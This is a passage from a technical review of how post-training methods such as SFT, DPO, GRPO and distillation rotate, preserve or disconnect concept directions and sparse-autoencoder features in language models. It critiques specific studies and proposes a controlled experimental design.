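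The drift figures only partly confirm the rotation, though Nabi treats them as confirming it. Drift was largest in the last layer, where the direction had partly recovered. Much of the movement in the late layers may have been a shift common to both kinds of prompt, which raises drift without rotating the difference in means. If so, the change in the middle layers would be more specific to the distinction between reasoning and recall.

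### Did Nabi compare the checkpoint with its parent?

Qwen publishes both Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has only been pretrained, and Qwen3-0.6B, which has also been post-trained and already has a thinking mode that users can switch on and off. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Qwen3-0.6B-GRPO-GSM8K-Think-Liger* and Featherless' *Qwen3 0.6B GRPO GSM8K Think* (2025) both list the post-trained model as the checkpoint's parent.

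Nabi calls the starting model a "custom Qwen3-0.6B base implementation" but doesn't name the weights. The comparison isolates one GRPO run if they were Qwen3-0.6B, but if they were Qwen3-0.6B-Base, it also includes all of Qwen's post-training, and the rotation could have little to do with reinforcement learning. In OLMo 3, the largest rotation in the harmfulness directions came between the base model and the SFT model, so using the Base weights by mistake could produce a result much like Nabi's.

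Nabi may have used the right parent, though the evidence is slight. Open Post-Training System's *Qwen3-0.6B RLVR-GRPO*, the model page for an earlier GRPO checkpoint from Nabi's project, lists Qwen3-0.6B as the checkpoint's "base model", so Nabi may use "base" for any starting point.

The size of the change suggests the opposite. The GRPO run was short, ending at checkpoint 180. That checkpoint scored 60.7% on GSM8K's test questions, while its parent scored 56.3% when the checkpoint's developer tested it and 59.6% in the official figures. It would be surprising if such light training lowered the average cosine between the two models' final activations on the same prompt to 0.49. The software could also have lowered the cosines, even between identical models, if the custom implementation saved activations at a slightly different point in each layer from the code that ran the GRPO checkpoint.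 Running both of Qwen's models and the GRPO checkpoint through the same code would settle the question.

Nabi also never applied the old direction to the new activations. Each AUROC comes from a direction computed on the same checkpoint, so the study doesn't measure probe transfer or steering transfer. The old direction might still work well as a probe. If the classes lie 6 noise standard deviations apart, with equal noise in every direction, the old direction would have an AUROC of 0.97 at a cosine of 0.45, and 0.77 at the cosine of 0.17 found near layer 15. These are estimates, but Nabi saved all the activations needed to measure the values directly.

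### What this means for training with a fixed direction

The question matters for DiRL, a training method that depends on a direction staying valid. Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, designed it to make GRPO favour reasoning over the recall of memorised patterns. They compute a direction once, from the starting model's final layer, as the difference in means between prompts that need reasoning and prompts that need memory. During training they average the final-layer activations over each answer and project the average on this direction. Answers with a positive projection count as reasoning and the rest as memorisation. The reward for answer $i$ becomes

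$$\tilde{R}_i = \begin{cases} R_i + \lambda_{+}\,\nu_i & \text{if the answer counts as reasoning} \\ R_i - \lambda_{-}\,\nu_i & \text{if it counts as memorisation} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and $\lambda_{+}$ and $\lambda_{-}$ set the strength of the adjustment. The novelty score $\nu_i$, from 0 to 1, measures how much the answer would change the model in ways that the other reasoning answers would not. With both strengths at 1 and a novelty of 0.4, a correct answer's value rises from 1 to 1.4 if it counts as reasoning and falls to 0.6 if it counts as memorisation. If the direction stopped tracking reasoning partway through training, these adjustments would become more or less arbitrary.

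Xia and colleagues tested directly whether the direction is stable, although Nabi writes that DiRL assumes this without testing it directly. They recomputed the direction at successive checkpoints and also used the original direction to classify the new activations.

| | Nabi | Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3-0.6B, version unclear | Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base |
| Training | GRPO on GSM8K, run by another developer | GRPO with the DiRL reward on MATH |
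| Layers compared | All 28 | The final layer |
| Rotation | 63 degrees at the average cosine, 80 at the lowest | 5.75 degrees (1.7B) and 4.86 degrees (4B) |
| Old direction on new activations | Not tested | Accuracy from 0.926 to 0.924 (1.7B), above 0.84 throughout (4B) |

The angles Xia and colleagues found correspond to cosines of 0.995 and 0.996. These are the best evidence so far that a direction can survive RLVR, because the parent models are known and the old direction was put to use.

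The choice of layer probably doesn't explain the gap between the studies, since Nabi found the most drift in the final layer. The learning rate could explain it, because a lower rate should turn any direction less. Xia and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the rate in the GRPO runs by Elcock and colleagues, which left the separation ratios near 1. Xia and colleagues credit the KL penalty, but their coefficient was only 0.001, and in other experiments GRPO changed a model about as little without the penalty. Nabi's checkpoint may have been trained at a higher learning rate, or Nabi may have compared it with the wrong parent model.

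The stability test leaves some doubts about how DiRL uses its direction. The direction comes from activations on prompts, but DiRL applies it to activations on answers. It also uses zero as the threshold, which may not lie midway between the classes. On AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems, only 40% of the 1.7B model's answers counted as reasoning even after DiRL training. The model seems unlikely to have memorised the other 60%, so the labels are probably rough.

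DiRL raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 64.6% with ordinary GRPO to 68.5% for the 1.7B model, and from 77.4% to 83.0% for the 4B model. Xia and colleagues showed that removing parts of the method made it worse. They did not try a random direction, or one recomputed at intervals during training, so it is unclear how much the gains depend on the direction being accurate. Nabi also cautions that a fixed direction can help training whether or not it stays aligned with the model. This gives anyone using DiRL a reason to repeat the stability test whenever they raise the learning rate or train for longer.

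### Reasoning gains with frozen weights

Reinforcement learning can achieve much of its effect without rotating any directions. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all of a model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector per layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, that meant training 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or about 131,000 numbers, compared with the model's 8 billion weights. Across four models and two maths datasets, they found that the vectors often matched full reinforcement learning and were always competitive with it.

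These vectors start at zero, and training adjusts them in whatever way makes correct answers more likely. The concept directions discussed so far were instead computed from contrasting examples.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, studied how they work. They gave these average accuracies over six maths benchmarks.

| | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
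|---|---|---|
| Starting model, sampling at random | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Starting model, always taking the most probable token | 24.8% | 21.5% |
| With trained vectors at every layer | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| After full reinforcement learning | 43.8% | 26.4% |

Relative to the top row, the vectors recover about 96% of the gain from full training in both models. But Llama can achieve two thirds of its gain without any training, by always choosing the most probable token. Much of what Llama learned from reinforcement learning may therefore have been to answer less randomly. Qwen's gain is more substantial.

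In Qwen, the last layer's vector mainly makes the answer start with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama, the corresponding word is "Step", and the effect is smaller. Vectors in earlier layers work better but are harder to explain. A vector at layer 14 of Qwen raised accuracy to 40.0% by itself, achieving 87% of the gain from full training.

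Adding a vector at layer 14 shifts both class means there equally, so on the same text the difference in means at that layer would not change. Directions in earlier layers would not change either. Thresholds set before the vector was added could still fail, and directions in later layers could change because those layers process the shifted activations nonlinearly. A model can therefore gain most of the benefit of reinforcement learning while half of its layers keep their concept directions. This does not show that full reinforcement learning also preserves those directions, because two models can score the same and differ internally.

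### Moving the trained vectors to related models

Sinii and colleagues also added vectors trained on one model to related models. The table shows the transfers from base models, and its last column gives the steering transfer. The Math models are versions of Qwen2.5 that specialise in mathematics.

| Vectors trained on | Added to | Accuracy without vectors | With the transferred vectors | With its own vectors | Steering transfer |
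|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B base | Instruct | 13.4% | 23.2% | 23.8% | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B base | Math | 11.3% | 19.5% | 34.1% | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base | Instruct | 35.8% | 37.5% | 38.9% | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base | Math | 14.3% | 23.4% | 42.8% | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | Instruct, with the base model's prompt template | 3.3% | 17.0% | 21.8% | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | Instruct, with a different template | 11.8% | 11.7% | 26.1% | −0.01 |

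Their conclusion that instruction tuning and other fine-tuning largely preserve the directions associated with better maths performance is too strong. The 0.94 for the smaller Qwen model is impressive, but the 0.55 for the larger one corresponds to a gain of under 2 points, and Llama's 0.74 disappears with another template. The vectors may correct how a model responds to one prompt format, which would fit the finding that some of them mostly change an answer's first word.

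Vectors transferred less well from the Instruct models back to their base models, keeping 28–38% of the effect. Vectors from the 7B Math model kept 74% of the effect in the 7B base model but made the 7B Instruct model slightly worse.

None of these transfers is between models that differ only by RLVR. Sinii and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make the vectors, and the receiving models differ from the donors mainly in instruction tuning or specialised maths training. The experiment shows how well RL-trained vectors survive such differences, but not whether a truth or refusal direction would survive RLVR. Xia and colleagues provide more direct evidence on that question, though only for one kind of direction. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) provides weaker evidence that information survives RLVR. It compared models that represent the meaning of text. Those built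 from RLVR-trained models did no better overall than those built from the corresponding base models, so RLVR does not seem to have made general semantic information easier to use.

### A direction that steers only after training

Distillation can give a direction already present in the base model a new effect. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, steered R1-Distill models on behaviours such as backtracking, in which a model stops partway through a solution and tries another approach, often with the word "Wait". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, later asked whether the direction for backtracking was present before distillation. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek trained from it.

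1. Have the reasoning model solve 300 problems in ten categories, and have GPT-4o mark the sentences where it backtracks.
2. Run both the base model and the reasoning model over this text, and save the activations at layer 10.
3. Take the tokens shortly before each backtracking sentence. Ward and colleagues describe a window of five tokens that starts 12 tokens ahead, usually around the beginning of the previous sentence.
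4. Average the activations in these windows and subtract the average over the text as a whole.

A vector taken from activations before the word "Wait" is more likely to capture something that leads to backtracking. In the reasoning model, these vectors also worked better than vectors taken from the backtracking sentence itself.

The base model and the reasoning model both represent whatever the vector captures, but only the reasoning model responds to it by backtracking. The vectors from the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. When Ward and colleagues added either vector to the reasoning model, it wrote "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but when they added either one to the base model, it didn't backtrack at all.

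This is possible because a direction's effect depends on the later layers as well as on the direction. As a simplification, suppose the later layers compute the log-odds of writing "Wait" as $a + w^{\top}x$, where $x$ is the activation at layer 10. Adding $\alpha d$ to the activation then changes the log-odds by

$$\alpha\, w^{\top} d$$

Let the steering direction be $d$ = (1, 0) and the steering strength be $\alpha$ = 2. If $w$ = (0, 1) in the base model, steering has no effect on "Wait". If distillation changes $w$ to (0.8, 1), the same steering adds $\alpha\, d \cdot w$ = 1.6. Distillation has then connected $d$ to a new behaviour without changing $d$ itself, which is the reverse of disconnection.

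Ward and colleagues found some support for an indirect effect of this kind. The base model's vector did not point towards the output vectors for words such as "wait". So it doesn't directly make those words more likely, and later layers must turn it into backtracking.

Their experiment does not exclude the simpler explanation that the base model also responds to the vector, but starts with such low odds of backtracking that the response never shows. If steering raises its log-odds of writing "Wait" from −12 to −7, the probability only reaches 0.09%, which would be too low to notice in a few hundred answers. If distillation had raised the starting log-odds to −5, the same increase would take the probability to 50%. Distillation would then have mainly made backtracking more common, without needing to build a new connection. Measuring the base model's log-odds under steering, instead of counting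 words, would separate the two explanations.

Ward and colleagues tested whether the vector represents uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive. The base model was reading another model's reasoning, so its activations might reflect signs of an error or of doubt in that text. The vector is also a poor probe for backtracking, because it is active in many contexts, including some where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks when it is inactive. Ward and colleagues suspect that the vector is one of several signals that the reasoning model combines.

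Random noise added to the activations also made the reasoning model write "Wait" somewhat more often, which suggests that it tends to backtrack when its activations are unusual. But the backtracking vector had a much larger effect than noise, the average activation, or vectors for other reasoning steps such as deduction, so unusual activations don't fully explain its effect. This evidence covers only one reasoning model.

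The cosine of 0.74 after distillation is much higher than Nabi's 0.45 after GRPO. The concepts, texts and model sizes all differ, so this is only weak evidence that SFT preserves directions better than reinforcement learning does. The separation ratios would suggest the opposite.

### A direction that stops steering

The opposite change also seems to happen with R1-Distill. Liu and Sreedhar (2026), in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, wrote 470 questions that invite common errors of judgement, such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate two things together as more likely than one of them alone. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave the tempting wrong answer on 33.2% of the questions (its lure rate), compared with 25.5% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

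They fitted a linear probe to activations from just before the model starts its answer, and steered along the probe's direction. In the Instruct model, on the three kinds of question where it was most vulnerable, raising the steering strength from −5 to +5 steadily lowered the lure rate from 69% to 31% without making any answers incoherent. In R1-Distill, they tried four layers, including the one where the probe worked best. The lure rate varied by a few points with no consistent trend, even though a linear probe could still detect the bias distinction.

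The two models were trained separately from the same Llama 3.1 8B base model, so the direction's apparent disconnection from behaviour may not be an effect of distillation. Meta's post-training may have created the link between this direction and the answer in the Instruct model, in which case distillation had no link to break. Testing the base model in the same way would show whether the link existed before either kind of training.

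The timing of the answer could also matter. The Instruct model usually starts to answer soon after the prompt, whereas R1-Distill first writes a long passage of reasoning. A direction found before the first word of output may have little to do with the point at which R1-Distill settles on an answer. Liu and Sreedhar found that a linear probe separates the classes better at some points in the reasoning than at others, so adding a single direction at constant strength may not work well throughout.

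The steering may also have been too weak for R1-Distill, since Liu and Sreedhar used the same scale in both models. In a further test on R1-Distill's final answers, steering had no effect on the lure rate, but it also barely changed the model's predictions on the prompt. Matching the vectors by their effect on unrelated text, as Sadeghi and Becker do, would give a better comparison. Liu and Sreedhar therefore limit their claim to constant steering at a fixed scale and leave open whether calibrated steering would work.

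Even the success in the Instruct model needs to be checked against random vectors of equal strength. *CogBias* (2026) tested steering directions for several families of cognitive bias in Llama and Qwen models. In all eight combinations of direction and model, it found no statistically significant difference between the learned direction and either random directions or directions at right angles to it. The steady fall of 38 points in Llama is much harder to attribute to general disturbance than a small change would be. Still, the random-vector control would show how much of the fall is specific to the bias direction, and therefore how much of the effect R1-Distill could have lost.

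## Does post-training delete concepts or create new ones?

Studies of single directions start from a chosen concept, such as refusal or backtracking, so they can't reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. Other methods learn a model's concepts from its activations, without a predefined list. Their results suggest that post-training mostly reuses concepts the base model already has. Some concepts seem to exist only in the chat model, but many of the first examples turned out to be artefacts of the method.

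### Learning a dictionary of concepts

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. For an activation $x$ it computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j\,w_j$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Researchers call each dictionary entry a feature, with direction $w_j$ and activation strength $z_j$. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. People then name the features by reading the texts that activate them most. Post-training could change a feature's direction, or change only which texts activate the feature.

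Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained separate autoencoders on the base and chat versions of three models and then swapped them. If chat training had added many new directions, the base model's autoencoder should have failed on the chat model's activations. They replaced the activations in a middle layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's predictive ability survived:

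$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss when the autoencoder's reconstructions replace the activations, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss when zeros replace them. For Mistral 7B's chat model, the normal loss was 1.70 and the loss with zeros was 10.37. The loss was 1.80 with the base model's autoencoder and 1.78 with the chat model's own, so the two recovered 98.9% and 99.0% of the gap between the loss with zeros and the normal loss. Results for Qwen 1.5 0.5B were similar.

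This measure is lenient because zeroing a whole layer damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. The share of variance explained differed more, at 61% for the base autoencoder and 69% for the chat model's own. The test text also came from the Pile, a general collection of documents, where a concept that matters only in chat would hardly affect the loss. On about 50 instructions and replies, both autoencoders did worse but still performed about equally.

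The swapped autoencoders failed in two cases. The first was activations with unusually large norms, mostly at the start-of-text marker and line breaks. These made up under 1% of tokens, and Kissane and colleagues left them out of the scores. The second was the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differed more than usual.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on six newer pairs from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching from web text to chat text raised the unexplained share of the variance by about 5%, while switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2–3%. The Qwen models showed almost no loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in their pretraining data.

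On 13–17% of tokens, the base and chat models' activations clearly differed, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. The base autoencoders could still reconstruct the chat activations on these tokens, but often with different features. The number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active features per model, that means 18 to 67 in common. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift and conclude that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts. They chose the tokens whose activations differed most, so some loss of overlap was inevitable. Adding random noise of the same size would show how much of the loss is specific to training.

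Feature drift could explain why a concept direction turns when the dictionary stays the same. If the autoencoder reconstructs activations well, the difference in means is approximately

$$d \approx \sum_j \big(\bar{z}_j^{+} - \bar{z}_j^{-}\big)\,w_j$$

where $\bar{z}_j^{+}$ and $\bar{z}_j^{-}$ are feature $j$'s average activations with and without the concept. Suppose two features at right angles contribute with weights 3 and 1 before training, and 1 and 3 after it. The cosine between the old and new directions is then only 0.6, although neither feature's own direction has moved. The low cosine for refusal in Llama 3.1 is therefore compatible with the success of base autoencoders on chat models.

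### Features that seem to exist only in the chat model

A base autoencoder can't show what a new concept would look like, because its dictionary contains only the base model's features. Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024 to get around this. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models. It reads both models' activations on the same token and computes one set of feature strengths $f_j$, but gives each feature a separate vector for each model:

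$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

The angle between a feature's two vectors shows whether it has rotated. Their lengths show how much each model uses it:

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

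A value of 0.5 means the vectors are equally long. A concept that exists only in the chat model should have a base vector of length zero and so a value of 1, while a deleted concept should have a value of 0.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the reverse inference can fail, because a feature can score 1 even when both models have the concept. To keep few features active, the original crosscoder adds an L1 penalty to its loss, proportional to $f_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$, which causes two problems.

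The penalty can shrink a weak vector to nothing. In a simplified case with one feature, suppose a concept contributes an amount $c$ to a model's activation and the crosscoder reconstructs an amount $t$. Minimising $(c - t)^2 + \lambda t$ gives

$$t = \max\big(0,\ c - \lambda/2\big)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a concept with a contribution of 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model gets reconstructed contributions of 2.5 and 0. The concept looks new, although training only strengthened it.

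The crosscoder can also split one shared concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. The penalty is the same for two separate features as for one shared feature, so it does not discourage the split. Minder and colleagues found such pairs whose vectors had a cosine similarity of 1.

To detect both problems, they took each supposedly chat-only feature and asked how well it explained the base model's activations. They found the multiple $\beta$ that gives the best fit,

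$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\|^2$$

and divided it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. In Gemma 2 2B, the original method labelled 3,176 features chat-only, and most of them failed a stricter version of this test. Minder and colleagues saw similar problems in Llama 3 models and in models trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning and medicine.

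Their remedy was BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features instead of penalising the length of their vectors. Under this limit, splitting a concept into two features uses one more place than sharing a single feature. The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer features labelled chat-only, but most of them passed the test. They included features for harmful requests, stereotypes, false claims by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, jokes, and requested answer length.

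Some of these features clearly affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features with the highest $\Delta$ in the BatchTopK crosscoder and split them into halves by $\Delta$. They added each half's contributions to the base model's activations and passed the result through the later layers of the chat model. Near the start of the answer, the half with the higher $\Delta$ closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions, while the other half closed 6%. Over full answers, even the whole dictionary closed only 59% of the gap. The part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more, so the crosscoder may have missed some chat-specific concepts.

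It's also unclear whether training created the features that remained. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now activates on different inputs. About 40% of the chat-only features activate mainly on the markers that separate the turns of a chat. A base model is unlikely to represent a user's request at such a marker, so a feature for harmful requests could look new there even if the base model represents harmfulness at the end of the request. The chat-only features would then be consistent with feature drift.

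### Crosscoders across training methods

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) used crosscoders to compare SFT with GRPO. They trained Qwen3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B base models with each method on the same 47,000 maths problems. With both methods, the trained model shared most features with the base model. After SFT, many other features were almost exclusive to the trained model, and some were almost exclusive to the base model. There were few of either after GRPO. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct showed the same pattern.

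Their crosscoders used the same type of L1 penalty that Minder and colleagues criticised, so the extreme features could be shared features whose strength changed greatly, rather than new or deleted concepts. The result is better evidence that SFT changed more features than GRPO did, which fits the separation ratios from Elcock and colleagues. The training method may not be the only cause of that difference, because SFT trained the model on another model's worked solutions, whereas GRPO trained it on its own, and SFT's learning rate was 50 times as high.

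Shi and colleagues also report that SFT's distinctive features stabilise early in training, while GRPO's keep changing until late. They ranked the 50 most model-specific features at five checkpoints and compared the lists. The result is hard to interpret because they trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint and, as they note, features with the same number in different crosscoders need not correspond. If GRPO creates few distinctive features, its top 50 may also be mostly noise.

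Shi and colleagues then looked for features behind GRPO's improvements on other subjects, using only questions that the GRPO model answered correctly and the base model didn't. They found 50 such features in Qwen3 4B and 16 in Qwen2.5 7B. Boosting them in the base models corrected 12.5–56% of the answers, which they take as evidence that the base models already had the necessary knowledge. But the base models had got all these questions wrong, so changing their answers could raise the score but not lower it. On OpenBookQA, which has four options per question, random guessing would get 25% right, compared with gains of 36% and 12.5%. Boosting random features would be a useful control.

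Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared six preference-training methods on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. All six preserved most of the starting model's features. They report that DPO rotated more of the shared features and ORPO weakened many of them. After DPO, the AUROC of a newly trained probe for preferred answers fell slightly in two models, from 0.91 to 0.88 in Llama 3.2 3B and from 0.94 to 0.91 in Qwen3 4B, and stayed at 0.85 in SmolLM3 3B.

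The crosscoder results are not reliable enough to rank the methods. About 95% of the dictionary was inactive by the end of training. In 17 of the 18 comparisons, a feature counted as exclusive to the trained model if its vector was even slightly longer in that model than in the other. The researchers also compared different layers for different methods. ORPO used ten times DPO's learning rate and cut Llama's score on a conversation benchmark from 6.3 to 2.1, so the weakened features may reflect general damage to the model. All three starting models had already been post-trained, so the study can't show what a first round of post-training creates.

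Neither study follows a model through SFT, DPO and RLVR in turn, and neither uses the BatchTopK correction. Other papers have adopted the correction, including *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which compares unrelated models. Applying it to successive OLMo 3 checkpoints would test more directly when chat-only features appear.

In a later paper, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method that needs no dictionary. They subtracted a model's activations before fine-tuning from those after it, using the first few tokens of random text. For models fine-tuned on a narrow subject, the difference revealed that subject. Such a general shift can occur without changing any concept direction.

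### Political features that fall silent

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) studied how post-training affects partisan language in Llama 3.1 8B. Tam trained a probe on the Instruct model's layer 18 activations to separate tweets by Republican and Democratic members of Congress, and it reached an AUROC of 0.935. Tam then gave the base and Instruct models 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Medicare for All would", and projected their activations onto the probe's direction, where positive scores were on the Republican side. A sparse autoencoder trained on activations for the tweets yielded five features with recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or advocacy on abortion and guns.

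| | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Range of partisan scores | −0.50 to 1.25 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Different features active across the 84 prompts | 706 | 244 |
| Five policy features | Active on a few prompts | Never active |

The base model often continued the sentences in a partisan voice, while the Instruct model listed several points of view. Tam concludes that RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) left the partisan direction in place, reduced its variance and disconnected it from the model's output. But Meta's published recipe for the Instruct model used SFT and DPO, so the comparison measures their combined effect.

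The direction exists in the Instruct model, since the probe works there, but the evidence that it came from the base model is weaker. Tam trained no probe on the base model, and cautions that the base model's scores therefore can't be read as partisan leanings. The base model scored 1.25 for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and −0.50 for the American Civil Liberties Union, which suggests that the direction represents something similar in both models. Testing the probe on the base model's activations for the same tweets would show whether it does.

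The compression may also come partly from the chat format. The Instruct model's answers often repeat the start of the prompt, as if it had received a message to answer rather than a sentence to finish. If so, Tam may have read its activations at a chat marker that was the same for every prompt, which would make both the scores and the active features more alike. The compression is in the spread of scores across prompts, so it differs from a fall in the separation ratio, which concerns the distance between Republican and Democratic text.

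Tam also steered both models with two of the policy features. On political prompts, the base model's text became more partisan, while the Instruct model's stayed balanced. But Tam had earlier changed the Instruct model's political stance by steering along the full partisan direction, so the partisan concept can still affect its output. The Instruct model may tend so strongly to list several views that steering with one feature isn't enough to change this.

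### Does a silent feature count as deleted?

The policy features' silence on 84 prompts is weak evidence that post-training deleted them. In the base model, the anti-Biden feature was active on one prompt, the one about the Heritage Foundation. If its true rate is 1 in 84, the chance of seeing no activations in another 84 similar prompts is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{84}\right)^{84} \approx 0.37$$

so its silence could easily be chance. The feature for advocacy on abortion and guns was active on six prompts in the base model, and for that rate the chance is only about 0.2%. Its silence probably reflects a real change. But three of the six prompts were about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car, so the change may have little to do with politics.

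A feature can also be inactive even though the model still represents the concept. Tam's autoencoder keeps the 64 strongest features for each token and sets the others to zero, so a policy feature can be zeroed if formal style or list formatting activates other features more strongly.

Training can't delete a direction from activation space. It can only stop earlier layers from writing the concept along that direction, or stop later layers from using it. The first change would count as deleting the concept if no text made the activations reflect it and no fresh probe could find it in another direction. The Instruct model doesn't meet this standard for partisanship, because the probe still separates the tweets. At most, its partisan direction is disconnected from behaviour, which is one of the five outcomes for a concept direction. DPO similarly changed GPT-2's output but left the toxic value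 vectors that can produce the old output.

To show that a feature is gone, researchers would need to give the trained model texts that strongly activated the feature in the parent, such as the tweets, and check for weak activation as well as zeros. Base-only features in a crosscoder would be good candidates for this test, but Minder and colleagues concentrated on chat-only features and left the base-only ones largely unexplored.

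### Does further training undo a change written into the weights?

In all of these cases, researchers have to infer what the parent model contained. It's easier to tell what survives if they put a known change into the model first. Researchers normally add a steering vector while the model runs, but a fixed vector added at some layer has the same effect as a bias term, so they can save it in the weights.

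*Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?* (2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested whether such changes survive ordinary further training. The researchers made broadly similar changes to five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One change made answers shorter and another affected refusals. They then trained the models further with SFT or RLHF.

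The behaviour survived when the new training data didn't contradict it and weakened when they did. Yet further training reversed less than 2% of the change in the weights in every condition, even where much of the original behaviour returned. The researchers conclude that the models developed other pathways that reduced the effect of the change.

That explanation is plausible, but the 2% figure doesn't establish it. Fine-tuning usually makes small changes to many weights, so most of any particular edit should remain in place. Small changes elsewhere could together cancel the edit's effect. An inserted change may also be easier to bypass than a concept that the model learned in pretraining and uses in many contexts. Still, the result means that developers can't tell whether a steering change still works just by inspecting the edited weights. They have to test the model's behaviour again after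 each round of training.

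## How should a fair comparison be controlled?

No published study seems to have trained copies of one checkpoint with SFT, DPO and RLVR on the same prompts and then measured concept directions in all of them. A fair comparison would also need to use the same chat template for every model and enough prompts to estimate each direction well, because a direction can otherwise appear to change when it hasn't.

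### One parent and one set of prompts

Every run should start from the same parent model. Otherwise, differences that existed before training will look like effects of the method. A parent that already answers in chat format is best, because then no method has to teach the format as well as the task. The task needs answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

DPO needs a right and a wrong answer to each problem, and GRPO learns nothing from a problem when its attempts all pass or all fail. Researchers could therefore sample several answers to each problem from the parent model, keep the problems with mixed results, and use only those in every run. Otherwise, the methods can train on different prompts, as ORPO and SFT did in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. The mismatch was milder in the study by Elcock and colleagues, where GRPO could train on 324 programming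 problems that SFT could not use because they had unit tests but no reference solution.

Six runs would help to separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the text.

| Run | Text it learns from | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, outside answers | Correct answers from another model | The usual form of SFT |
| SFT, own answers | Correct answers from the parent | Who wrote the answers, compared with SFT on outside answers |
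| DPO, own answers | The same correct answers, each paired with a wrong one from the parent | Preference training, compared with SFT on own answers |
| RLVR | Answers the model writes during training | Fresh answers and GRPO's loss, compared with DPO |
| SFT, RLVR answers | Correct answers from the RLVR model | The loss, compared with RLVR |
| Neutral text | Ordinary documents | Drift that any training would cause |

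Two studies suggest what SFT on RLVR answers might do. In a small image classifier, Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning itself. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that language models also forgot less when SFT used answers produced by reinforcement learning. If concept directions behave like skills, their survival will depend more on the text a model learns from than on the loss. Nikolich and colleagues' comparison of six losses can't settle this, because their GRPO training never used freshly generated answers.

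The neutral-text run is there because any training moves a model somewhat. Suppose a direction has a cosine of 0.85 with the parent's after SFT, and 0.88 after equally many updates on encyclopaedia articles. SFT would then have added little to the drift that training causes anyway. A purer version of this control trains on unfiltered answers from the parent. At the start of training, the average gradient on such answers is zero,

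$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]_{\theta=\theta_0} = 0$$

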